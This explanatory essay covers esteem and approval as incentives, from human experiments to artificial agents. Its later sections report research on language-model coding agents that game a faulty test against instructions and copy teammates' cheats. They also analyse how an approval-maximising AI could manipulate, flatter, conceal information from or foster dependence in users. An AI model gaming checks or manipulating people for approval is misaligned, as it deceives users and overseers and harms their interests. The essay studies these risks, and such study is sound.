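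In the charity experiments, participants earned points in a task, and the points became donations. Each participant did the task under three conditions. In one, their scores stayed private. In another, the scores stayed private but participants also earned money for themselves. In the third, other participants might see their scores.

Before starting, participants answered 18 questions about how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, for others to see a score in a given range. Their answers could affect whether their score was shown, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. Because everyone answered for both low and high scores, the researchers could estimate how the value of recognition changes with performance.

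Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of these experiments and corrected two minor coding errors, which did not change the conclusions. The table uses the corrected estimates. Its last two columns come from curves fitted to participants' answers.

| Sample | Participants | Average private score | Points added by recognition | Points added by pay | Score at which being seen is worth $0 | Value of being seen at the average score with recognition |
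|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 968 | 808 | 104 | 186 | about 540 | about +$0.40 |
| Berkeley laboratory | 384 | 990 | 135 | 177 | about 980 | about +$0.40 |
| Boston University class | 118 | 816 | 116 | 132 | about 1,480 | about −$2.00 |

Recognition raised scores by a similar amount in all three samples, but its effect on welfare differed. A typical online participant would have paid a little for others to see her score, whereas a typical member of the Boston class would have paid about $2 to hide it. An organiser who looked only at the points would have considered recognition a success in both. Fries reports that the estimated effect on total welfare was positive in some samples, negative in others and too small to measure in the rest. The Boston result comes from only 118 people, but it is plausible that a low score is more embarrassing in front of classmates than in front of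 strangers online.

In the simple model, an average performer neither gains nor loses from being seen. This is roughly true of the Berkeley sample if performance is compared with the average private score. The online participants set themselves a lower standard and the Boston students a much higher one, so their image payoffs did not cancel out.

Payoffs can also fail to cancel out if people lose more from falling short of the standard than they gain from exceeding it by the same amount. Recognition then lowers total image payoffs even when the average performer exactly meets the standard. The online answers followed this pattern. The estimates from the YMCA exercise experiment also suggested it, and Bénabou and Tirole cite the study as a case in which seeking a reputation leaves people worse off in total. In the Berkeley and Boston samples, the curves were not distinguishable from straight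 lines.

A small trial can also mislead about the effects of a large programme. A Berkeley student who scores 1,000 looks slightly better than average when the average is 990, but the same score would look worse than average if recognition raised everyone's score by 135. Butera and colleagues accounted for this shift with structural models, which estimate people's preferences and then calculate how they would behave under other conditions. The models' results therefore depend partly on the assumption that people judge themselves against the average.

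It also depends on assuming that everyone in a sample has the same attitude to recognition. When Fries fitted a separate curve for each participant, the shapes varied substantially within each sample.

### Doesn't esteem count as welfare?

The calculation above counts esteem as welfare, so it already allows for the possibility that enjoying admiration makes up for the money a person gives up to get it. Leaving esteem out would not change the total loss of 0.045 per head, because image payoffs add up to zero, but it would change who bears the loss. Abstainers would lose nothing, and the only losers would be the 30% who join in because of image, compared with 65% of people when esteem is counted.

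Excluding people's enjoyment of the deed itself from welfare makes much more difference. Bénabou and Tirole include it but note arguments on both sides. If it is excluded, each new contributor represents a loss to the group of the full 0.8, and image concern does good only if ε is above 0.8, rather than 0.15.

People may choose to pay for esteem and still wish they had not been given the choice. The woman with a v of 0.55 prefers contributing to abstaining, but she would rather nobody had been watching. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue that the usual method of inferring welfare from choices has fundamental difficulties when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. The same problem affects experiments that ask people to put a price on recognition. A student may feel ashamed of paying to hide her score, or vain about paying to show it, and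 her answer could reflect those feelings as well as the value of being seen.

A better objection is that esteem can help people learn who is generous or hard-working, and so choose better friends, colleagues and leaders. The simple model leaves out this benefit. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that the total could be positive or negative if the model included what people later do with the information.

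### Approval that doesn't have to be shared out

Approval also does not have to be relative. When neighbours thank one farmer for cleaning an irrigation ditch, they can thank the other just as warmly. In the earlier example, praise worth 0.5 and blame worth 0.7 led both farmers to clean the ditch, and each farmer's payoff rose from 1 to 3.5.

But suppose the same neighbours use the same praise and blame to enforce a ritual that lowers each farmer's payoff by 1 and benefits nobody. A farmer who performs it gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and one who refuses gets −0.7. The threat of blame leads both to perform it, which leaves them worse off, even counting the praise, than the 0 each would get without the custom. If the neighbours used only praise, they would have to offer at least 1, and the farmers would not lose by accepting. A designer who makes approval non-relative therefore avoids the zero-sum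 problem but can still cause harm by relying on disapproval.

In an extension of their model, Bénabou and Tirole add a taste for conformity, so that people enjoy belonging to the larger group. If half the population contributes, the average benefit from conformity is 0.5 times the strength of this taste. If 80% contribute, it is 0.68 times, and if everyone does, it is the full amount. Someone who joins the majority now benefits the group, so when most people contribute, the best subsidy is larger than ε instead of smaller. But the average benefit is just as large if everyone abstains, so a taste for conformity doesn't favour useful customs over useless ones.

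### Whose payoff does an artificial agent sacrifice?

Now suppose that robots do the good deeds, and that they are programmed with the same numbers for v, cost and image as the people in the example. They behave in the same way, so an extra 30% again take part because of image concern. But if the robots have no feelings, nobody enjoys the deeds or suffers from the stigma. The owners still bear the cost of 0.8, in electricity, repairs and time that the robots could have spent on other work. The extra deeds are then worthwhile only if ε is above 0.8, as in the calculation that leaves out enjoyment. A designer who copied the human model, including its welfare calculation, would approve of a deed worth 0.2 to the public that cost an owner 0.8.

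A robot's reputation can still matter to its owner. If customers hire the robots they think best of, approval brings in money, much of which may otherwise have gone to the owners of rival robots. Some of this competition for customers may be useful, since customers who learn which robots are reliable can choose better.

Owners can also change how much their robots care about approval, a choice that people mostly lack. Suppose ε is 1. If every robot does the deed, each owner gains 1 and gives up 0.8, for a net gain of 0.2. An owner who reprograms her own robot to ignore both approval and the public good keeps the 0.8 and still gets almost all of the benefit from everyone else's robots. Every owner has the same incentive, but if they all act on it, each loses the net gain of 0.2.

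## What do artificial agents learn when their peers can approve and punish?

If other robots punished a robot for skipping the useful deed, and its owner lost more from the punishment than the 0.8 she saved, she would have no reason to reprogram it to skip the deed. But the other robots need a reason to punish and need to know which behaviour to punish. A designer can supply both by hand. Computer scientists have also built simulated agents that start with no idea of right and wrong and learn from one another's sanctions.

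### Learning what the group punishes

Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues describe one such agent, the Classifier Norm Model, in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. The agents move around a grid, collect food for points, and can fire a beam at any agent within range. A hit freezes the target for 25 time steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50. A second hit while the mark remains takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps. Whenever an agent has another in range, firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval.

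Every agent receives a public record of which agent had another in range of its punishment beam, what that agent could see, and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this record to a database of drivers honking at each other, which self-driving cars could use to learn a city's driving customs. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a scene whether the group would punish the agent in it.

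The prediction affects the agent's reward. If the agent fires when its classifier gives at least a 50% chance of punishment, it receives a bonus, α. If it fires when the classifier gives a lower chance, it receives a penalty, β, which was twice the bonus in the main experiments. If it doesn't fire, it gets neither. The agent's utility function therefore combines its points from the game with a term for punishing as the group does. The agent gets no bonus for winning approval, and learns to comply only because it loses time and points when it is hit.

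Early in training, agents fire almost at random, or to drive rivals away from food. If agents doing one thing happen to get hit slightly more often than agents doing another, the classifiers learn the difference. The bonus then encourages all the agents to fire in the same pattern, which makes the pattern clearer in the record that the classifiers learn from next.

Vinitsky and colleagues tried the model in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents eat and replant berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Everyone gains if the group plants mostly one colour, but the agents disagree about which, and each would rather eat than plant. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow only if the agents clear one of two kinds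 of pollution more than the other, so effort split evenly between them is wasted. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, which makes free riders easy to spot.

Over 20 runs of the harvest game and 10 of the pollution game, groups with the classifier collected more in total than groups using the same learning algorithm without it, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. In the harvest game, the leading colour came to fill more than half of the field on average. Agents with the classifier fired the beam about as often as those without it in the harvest game and more often in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from a change in how they used it.

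But the classifier learns only what the group punishes, which may not be what harms the group. Some groups in the harvest game settled on blue, which no agent favours. Suppose a berry is worth 2 to an agent that favours its colour and 1 to any other agent. The average berry is then worth 1.5 in an all-red field and 1 in an all-blue one. If growth is exactly proportional to a colour's share, a field split evenly between the three colours yields only a third as many berries, so its total value is about 0.44 on the same scale. A blue norm is much better than no norm, and nobody would lose if the whole group switched to red. But an agent that starts planting red on its own is likely to be punished.

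Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the design to see which mattered, using ten runs of the pollution game for each change. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen still did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as those with the public record. Making the bonus and penalty equal lowered returns slightly. Stopping the classifiers' learning after 50 million steps mattered most. When they kept learning, returns rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, a classifier gets no more examples of it and loses its ability to predict the group's disapproval. Another is that agents went on hitting cooperators by accident, and the classifiers learned to recommend this. Stopping the learning prevents both problems, but a group with a blue norm then keeps its incentive to defend blue.

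### Practising on pointless rules

Agents with the Classifier Norm Model have to learn what the norm is and how to enforce it at the same time. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) fixed the norm in advance to study how agents learn to enforce and comply with it.

In an experiment by Köster and colleagues, eight agents foraged for berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, every further berry it ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard for the agent to connect the loss with its cause. Some populations had no rules. In others, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one appeared to change colour to the other agents but not to itself. A third group of populations had this taboo and another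 on a harmless berry, which the researchers call a "silly rule".

An agent that punishes an innocent agent loses 20 points, and its target loses 35. If the target has broken a taboo, the punisher gains 15 points instead, but the target still loses 35, so the group loses 20 in total. The group recovers this loss only if the punishment stops an agent from eating about seven berries while poisoned.

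An April 2021 manuscript of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, follows the populations through training. Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, successful punishments first rose as agents got better at catching offenders, then fell as agents stopped eating taboo berries. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (correlation of −0.79).

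The silly rule gave agents more practice at punishing offenders. Chasing and hitting an offender is the same skill whatever the offender ate, so practice with a pointless rule carries over to a useful one. Compliance doesn't carry over, because an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. Populations with both taboos spent less time poisoned than those with one. In tests that placed each agent alone in a room with a single berry or offender, agents from populations with both taboos had learned faster to avoid the poison and to punish.

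The effect on the group's total points was more limited. The researchers divided training into ten periods. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a clear gain from the silly rule only in the third and fourth. Later, the losses from upholding a useless rule may have cancelled out the benefit. The published paper's abstract reports the gain but doesn't mention that it was temporary.

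The experiment shows that enforcement can teach agents something they could not discover alone. But the researchers had made one taboo worth learning, and the agents could not tell which one from what they observed. If the only taboo had been on the harmless berry, the agents would presumably have learned to enforce and obey it just as diligently, and would still have eaten the poisonous one.

### Praise and likes as rewards

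Agents can be motivated to win praise as well as to avoid punishment. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) bases agents on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. Neural networks act as each agent's dispositions, such as courage or generosity. Learning adjusts a disposition according to whether the resulting action increased or decreased the agent's eudaimonia, a Greek term for flourishing.

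Stenseke compares selfish agents with virtuous agents, for which the designer defines flourishing as receiving praise and avoiding blame. The simulated population must balance cooperation and self-interest, and the virtuous agents learned to deal with the cooperation problems. But a praise-seeking agent develops whatever dispositions earn praise, so its good character depends on the judgement of those around it.

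Approval can also shape the agent that gives it. Stenseke discusses a design by Govindarajulu and colleagues in which an agent that repeatedly reacts with pleasure to another agent's actions comes to treat that agent as a moral exemplar and copies its traits. Stenseke objects that people disagree about who is an exemplar, and that an imitator can be no more virtuous than the agent it imitates.

Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, give social rewards to agents based on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. The agents have assigned personalities and discuss a topic on a simulated social network. They can post, comment, send direct messages or do nothing, and they vote on one another's public contributions. In each round, an agent sees its previous reward and plans its next actions to earn a higher one, but its underlying model does not change.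 Some agents also get a tip from a "coach".

Schneider and colleagues wrote separate rewards for several motives that bring people to social media, including conversation, finding information and self-presentation. The self-presentation reward is the one that uses approval directly:

R = (1 − β) × (share of the agent's actions that are posts) + β × F

F = ½ × [1 + tanh(net likes per post ÷ number of other agents)]

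Net likes are likes minus dislikes, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps F between 0 and 1. The weight β sets how much approval counts compared with simply posting.

Suppose an agent shares a network with 10 others and takes four actions, two of them posts. Together the posts get 12 likes and 2 dislikes, or 5 net likes each. F is 0.73, and with β at 0.5 the reward is 0.62. Every agent can like every post, so esteem is not zero-sum here.

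Under this formula, an agent scores higher by posting and being universally disliked than by staying silent, unless β is above about 0.72. If it posts nothing, F is 0.5. If it only posts and everybody dislikes every post, F falls to 0.12, but the agent receives full marks for posting. A designer who set β at 0.5 might believe that approval and activity counted equally, but an agent that could only write unpopular posts would still do best to keep posting.

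With coaching, the agents developed stable patterns of interaction and formed networks similar to those of real online communities. Neither likes nor the number of posts measures whether what the agents wrote was true or useful, so an agent could earn a high reward in a network whose members liked each other's false posts.

### When approval decides which agents survive

Approval can also determine which agents remain in use. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of copies of one agent, which must repeatedly choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. For instance, an assistant might decide whether to send a document that somebody urgently wants but perhaps should not see. In each generation, people reward one choice. Agents that made that choice leave copies, and the others leave none.

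Suppose people reward finishing the task in 80% of generations and observing the rule in the other 20%. Everyone in a generation faces the same verdict, and each rewarded agent leaves two copies while the rest leave none. If all the agents always finish the task, the population dies out the first time people reward observing the rule. If 99% of them finish it, the population shrinks in the long run by about 21% per generation. An even split keeps its size constant. The population grows fastest, by about 21% per generation, when 80% of the agents finish the task and 20% observe the rule, which matches how often people reward each choice. But an agent that chooses with those same odds is rewarded only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always finished the task.

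This result requires a shared verdict. If each agent had its own judge, the verdicts would average out within a generation, and the population would grow fastest if everyone always finished the task.

Brennan and colleagues then ask how an agent could find the right balance. It could use fixed weights, as in the composite utility function U = m + ws. But if the agent puts any weight on the value of the task, a sufficiently valuable task will outweigh a rule, even one that people never approve of breaking. For example, the agent would share a document that nobody should share if the request were urgent enough.

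The alternative is to let the agent learn from experience how often people reward each choice in each situation. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation when the rewards reflect human judgements. In their model, the agent starts by finishing the task half the time. Once it has met a situation n times and people have rewarded finishing the task in k of them, it finishes the task with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n). If people have insisted on the rule all 100 times, the agent breaks it with a probability of about 1%.

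If the agent then moves to a test environment where an automatic scorer rewards only finished tasks, it will be breaking the rule half the time after another 100 encounters with the situation. But an inspector who checks one agent's choice at each encounter will probably see a violation within the first 12. If people had insisted on the rule 1,000 times, reversing the habit would take 1,000 encounters, but a violation would become likely after only 37. An agent that gives a fixed 10% weight to its latest experience reverses the habit within 7 encounters, however long people have spent socialising it.

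Brennan and colleagues found similar effects of memory in small neural networks that learned to predict which choice people would reward. In situations where people had never approved of a violation, a network that kept training on its entire history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 encounters per situation with the automatic scorer. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 encounters per situation.

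The networks are small, and Brennan and colleagues only propose an experiment on a language model. They also assume that agents cannot manipulate the people who judge them. Within these limits, socialisation works the same way in good and bad environments, so an agent surrounded by people who reward misconduct learns misconduct.

### How cheating spreads through a team

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what language-model agents do when they see a teammate get away with breaking a rule. In 17 preregistered experiments, about 20,000 agents each had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests of their code contained a mistake, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code that got round the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing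 code that recognised the faulty test and gave the answer it required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

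An accepted cheat could spread because the label suggests that the team approves of the method, or because the code shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Vaid varied the label and the code separately in experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, and no statement about what gets accepted | 4 of 68 (6%) |
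| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no statement | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", with the statement | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different experiments and the agents that saw only the statement worked alone. But it suggests that example had a larger effect than approval. Seeing a cheat was enough to sway nearly two-thirds of agents, and signs of approval swayed most of the others.

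The results for disapproval also suggest that agents learn from the example itself. Most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled "rejected". In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test, and an agent could run the visible tests itself to confirm that the method worked.

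Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating could therefore spread without any mark of approval, although on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

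It is also unclear whether the "accepted" label represents peer approval, since an automatic check produced it in most of the experiments. When the cheater recommended its own method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, almost the same as the 54 that cheated without the message. When an honest teammate posted a warning instead, only 18 did. The agents responded to a peer's disapproval but not to a peer's approval, at least when the approval came from the cheater.

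Agents may treat the label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. But they can also learn from it what will score well, which would matter to a reward-seeking agent even if it had no teammates. One of Vaid's experiments helps separate these explanations. It included a note in the record that the test was faulty, which made passing it a poor sign of good work. The note reduced copying from 86% to 44% in another OpenAI model, gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. Much of the label's effect on gpt-4.1 therefore seems to have come from making the work look acceptable, whereas gpt-5.6-luna was more willing to pass a test that it had been told was wrong.

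Models also differed in whether they copied cheats at all. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in a separate study by Hu and colleagues, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

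Seeing an accepted cheat could still affect agents' behaviour on the next problem. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%).

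### When does peer approval produce cooperation?

Peer sanctions helped in the simulations when agents punished behaviour that actually harmed the group. Köster and colleagues guaranteed this by making the poisonous berry taboo. In the harvest game, the agents had to find a norm for themselves, but agreeing on any colour was better than not agreeing. In Vaid's programming problems, by contrast, the automatic check rewarded exactly what the instructions prohibited, and the cheat then spread because the agents readily learned from teammates.

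The same could happen to a team of assistants preparing loan applications for new cafés. If the bank's software accepts an application that leaves out staff wages, the other assistants can find it in the shared files and learn that the omission works and that nobody minds. An assistant that knows about the wages can object, but Vaid's results suggest that objecting works better before the application is accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. A second warning helped further when the cheat was unlabelled. With one cheater in a team's record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did so after one warning, and 2 after two.

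Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, since agents could no longer copy them, but Vaid did not test this.

Agents also need to see the behaviour they are supposed to judge. In both of Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an agent's colour showed whether it had been working, and the classifier could learn only norms with a visible sign like this. If the café application gave a plausible total for costs but hid how it was calculated, the other assistants could approve of the application without knowing that anything was missing.

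Agents with longer memories keep norms longer, good or bad. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent that forgets nothing needs about as many corrections to abandon a bad habit as it received rewards for learning it. An agent with a short memory can be corrected quickly, but a few rewarded violations can undo the correction.

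## Why would an agent that maximises approval manipulate people?

Brennan and colleagues' model assumes that agents cannot manipulate the people who judge them. Without that assumption, an agent can raise its score either by doing things people approve of or by manipulating them into approving. Much of the early debate about this concerned a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

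### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, argued that rules such as Asimov's laws of robotics could not keep a very intelligent machine safe, because rules are ambiguous and the machine could search them for loopholes. He wanted to give machines something like emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness.

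Hibbard's machine is in the same position as an agent that seeks approval, because its reward depends on a human reaction that it can observe and influence. That reaction is happiness, which is not quite the same as approval, since people also smile at many things that no machine has done.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might be rewarded for the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values that serve their own interests.

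Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised a different problem when he asked whether a powerful machine of this kind would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

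Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that a machine could easily tell human smiles from tiny molecular smiley faces, but that this doesn't settle which of them it counts as a smile. Suppose the training photographs show smiles, frowns, cats and boats. A concept that includes only human smiles would fit all the photographs, and so would one that also includes molecular smileys. Because no smileys appeared in training, we can't tell from the photographs which concept the machine has learned. A machine with the second concept could see the difference between smileys and human smiles and still get its reward from smileys.

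In the mailing-list message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered an earlier version of the objection, which involved euphoria-inducing drugs and tiny mannequins. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long term, such as family life, freedom and meaningful work. Using himself as an example, he said that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice but has never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

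Hibbard's example only helps if the machine's values develop as his did. He rejects the tape recording because he cares about his wife as well as the sound of her happy voice. A machine could learn everything he knows about marriage and use it only to predict what will produce the next happy voice. If a recording produced the same reward with less effort, this knowledge would give the machine no reason to prefer the wife.

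Yudkowsky also described a failure that could happen even if the machine's concept of a smile matched ours exactly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work well. Once it is powerful enough, it can alter people's faces so that they smile permanently.

Hibbard (2012) wrote in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the "true error" in his proposal was that the machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the argument about smiley faces moot. Modifying humans is the more serious failure for approval-seeking agents, because better recognition can stop an agent from counting fake approval but not from producing real approval by bad means.

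### Why being loved is useful

In a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) described how an AI seeking human approval might give people drugs that cause them to approve. He also argued that an AI could benefit from approval even if its goal were something else. He imagined a company called Omniscience whose AI talks to everyone through personal electronic companions and learns in detail how people influence one another. If millions of users fell in love with the AI, or liked, respected or feared it, it could use its increased influence over them to pursue whatever its utility function rewarded.

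An AI told to maximise profits might seek people's affection because it helps sell things. An AI that maximises approval would seek affection as a goal in itself, and also because approval gives it influence that it can use to win more approval.

In Hibbard's framework, an AI lies to people or manipulates them only if doing so increases its expected utility, and he warned against thinking of manipulation as a drive that an AI has regardless of its design. A designer could in principle write a utility function that ranks every outcome involving manipulation below every outcome without it. But a function that counts only approval does not rank outcomes this way, so an agent maximising it would manipulate people if that won more approval than other methods.

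### A robot that reads faces

Engineers can now build a simple version of Hibbard's recogniser. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, combined existing programs that estimate emotions from faces and voices into a reward that a robot could receive at every moment:

reward = k₁ × (face score) + k₂ × (voice score)

Each score is a weighted sum of the estimated emotions. The designer chooses the weights, which determine how much each emotion raises or lowers the robot's reward. The designer also chooses k₁ and k₂, which set the relative importance of faces and voices.

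The programs make many mistakes. When Kingsford tested them on people who were not in the training data, the face program named the right emotion 69% of the time, and the voice programs only about a third of the time. Kingsford then compared the combined reward with human ratings of 437 ten-second YouTube clips, found by searching for terms such as "crying", "debate" and "senate hearing". People rated how desirable it would have been for a robot to cause each scene. The correlation was 0.49, so the reward accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Its worst errors were on neutral scenes, where it often misclassified excitement as fear or anger.

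COVID restrictions prevented Kingsford's laboratory from testing the reward with robots and people. Nobody in the YouTube clips was trying to raise the score, so the correlation doesn't show how well the reward would work once a robot was maximising it. For example, a robot might learn to avoid lively conversations because the program mistakes them for arguments.

Kingsford did anticipate one way for a robot to get a high score without deserving it. Kingsford considered including touch in the reward, since people generally touch things they like, but left it out for the time being, partly because some robot bodies or situations might encourage touching and so inflate the score. A furry robot, for example, would score higher than a metal one that behaved just as well.

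Hibbard wanted his machines to predict and promote long-term happiness, whereas Kingsford's reward includes only the emotions people are showing now. That reward, like an immediate rating, would favour a robot that tells an old man jokes over one that reminds him to take pills he hates.

### When does persuasion pay better than work?

Suppose an assistant has 10 units of effort to use on the woman with the café plan. It can put up to 6 units into useful work, such as checking her figures, and each of these brings her 1 unit of benefit and wins the assistant 1 unit of approval. It can put any amount of effort into persuasion, which wins p units of approval per unit of effort but brings her no benefit.

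If p is 0.5, the assistant does all the useful work and spends the remaining 4 units of effort on persuasion. It gets 8 units of approval and she gets 6 units of benefit. If p is 1.5, each unit of effort earns more approval when spent on persuasion than on work, so the assistant only persuades. It gets 15 units of approval and she gets no benefit.

The change happens suddenly when p passes 1, and someone who tracks only approval would hardly notice it. As p goes from 0.99 to 1.01, the assistant's approval rises from 9.96 to 10.10 units, while the user's benefit falls from 6 to 0.

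A designer could try to prevent this by adding the user's real benefit to the assistant's score, with a weight of w. A unit of work is then worth 1 + w to the assistant, while a unit of persuasion is still worth p. The assistant will favour work only if 1 + w is greater than p.

| Persuasive skill (p) | Weight on benefit (w) | Effort on work | Effort on persuasion | Approval | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
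| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

With a weight of 1, the assistant works at a p of 1.5 but stops working when p reaches 3. A larger weight raises the threshold without removing it. If p starts at 0.5 and doubles with each new version of the assistant, the fourth version stops working with a weight of 1, and the sixth with a weight of 9.

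Tests of the earlier versions would not reveal the danger. In a later telling of the smiley-face story, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the AI at first makes real people smile, which looks like experimental evidence that the method works.

The weight also helps only if the designer can measure the user's real benefit. If the designer instead asks her how much the assistant helped, persuasion can raise her answer too. If a unit of persuasion raises it as much as a unit of work does, w adds the same amount to the value of each, and the assistant stops working when p passes 1, however large w is.

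So far, the only harm from persuasion has been wasted effort. If each unit of effort spent on persuasion also reduces the user's benefit by 1 unit, and the designer gives this loss a weight of 1, the assistant keeps working until p reaches 3 instead of 2. It also leaves its spare effort unused unless p is above 1. Counting harm therefore discourages the assistant from using spare effort to manipulate the user, but a sufficiently persuasive assistant would still do so.

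The example doesn't show how large p is in practice. p is probably above zero even for fairly simple systems, since *REALab* (2020) cites 2013 research in which recommendation algorithms significantly influenced how much users said they enjoyed films and jokes.

### When the person comes to agree

Persuasion can also lose an agent approval at first but gain it more later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them, so the first one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and as long as the system keeps showing him more, each one scores +100. Over ten steps the total is 800, whereas leaving him alone scores 0. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions, each judged by his preferences at the time, will convert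 him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

Bob sincerely approves at the end. A designer who objects to the result has to explain why Bob's earlier preferences should count for more than his later ones. Sometimes they shouldn't. For example, the same numbers would fit a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones.

Hibbard's remedy was to judge outcomes by people's present values. His AI would model each person as they are now and use that model to score simulated futures between 0 and 1. Changing the real person wouldn't raise the score, because it would still come from the model of the person before the change.

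But judging everything by initial preferences can lock them in, as Carroll and colleagues point out. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. A therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a client who endorses his own unhealthy thoughts would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Hibbard also saw this problem. Few people today would want a world run on the prejudices of past centuries, so he proposed that the AI periodically relearn people's values, whether or not its current utility function favoured the change.

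Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count, such as using the present, initial or final ones. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would do nothing in many settings.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) explains that when an agent maximises a reward function while still learning it from a person, her feedback becomes a target for manipulation. The agent cannot manipulate the learning process if the reward function depends only on facts outside its control. For example, an assistant can influence a user's rating of its advice, but not how much she had saved before she met it.

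### Ways to win approval without earning it

Flattery is probably the easiest way to manipulate someone, because it takes only words. The café owner can't yet check whether her plan is "one of the best" the assistant has seen, and she would like to believe it. Timing could also help. Hibbard notes that people are more generous just after reading about people or animals in terrible circumstances, and an assistant could similarly ask for a rating just after cheering the owner up.

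Concealment leaves the user's judgement intact but hides information they need to judge well. The assistant could leave out the wages, or put them on the ninth page of a spreadsheet. Hibbard compares the second method to hiding unpopular provisions in complex legislation, and expects an AI that handles complexity better than people do to create more complexity. Because people object to being misled, such an AI would also have a reason to hide the fact that it was concealing information.

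An assistant can also make people depend on it. If the café owner stops consulting her accountant, nobody is left to tell her about the wages, and she becomes easier to persuade. Hibbard imagines the Omniscience AI steering people away from certain choices by not mentioning them, arranging peer pressure from friends, and spreading damaging gossip about people who make them. His own 2001 proposal was to reward machines when people want to be with them. This was meant to discourage machines from forcing their company on people, and it does, but it also gives them a reason to make people lonely without them.

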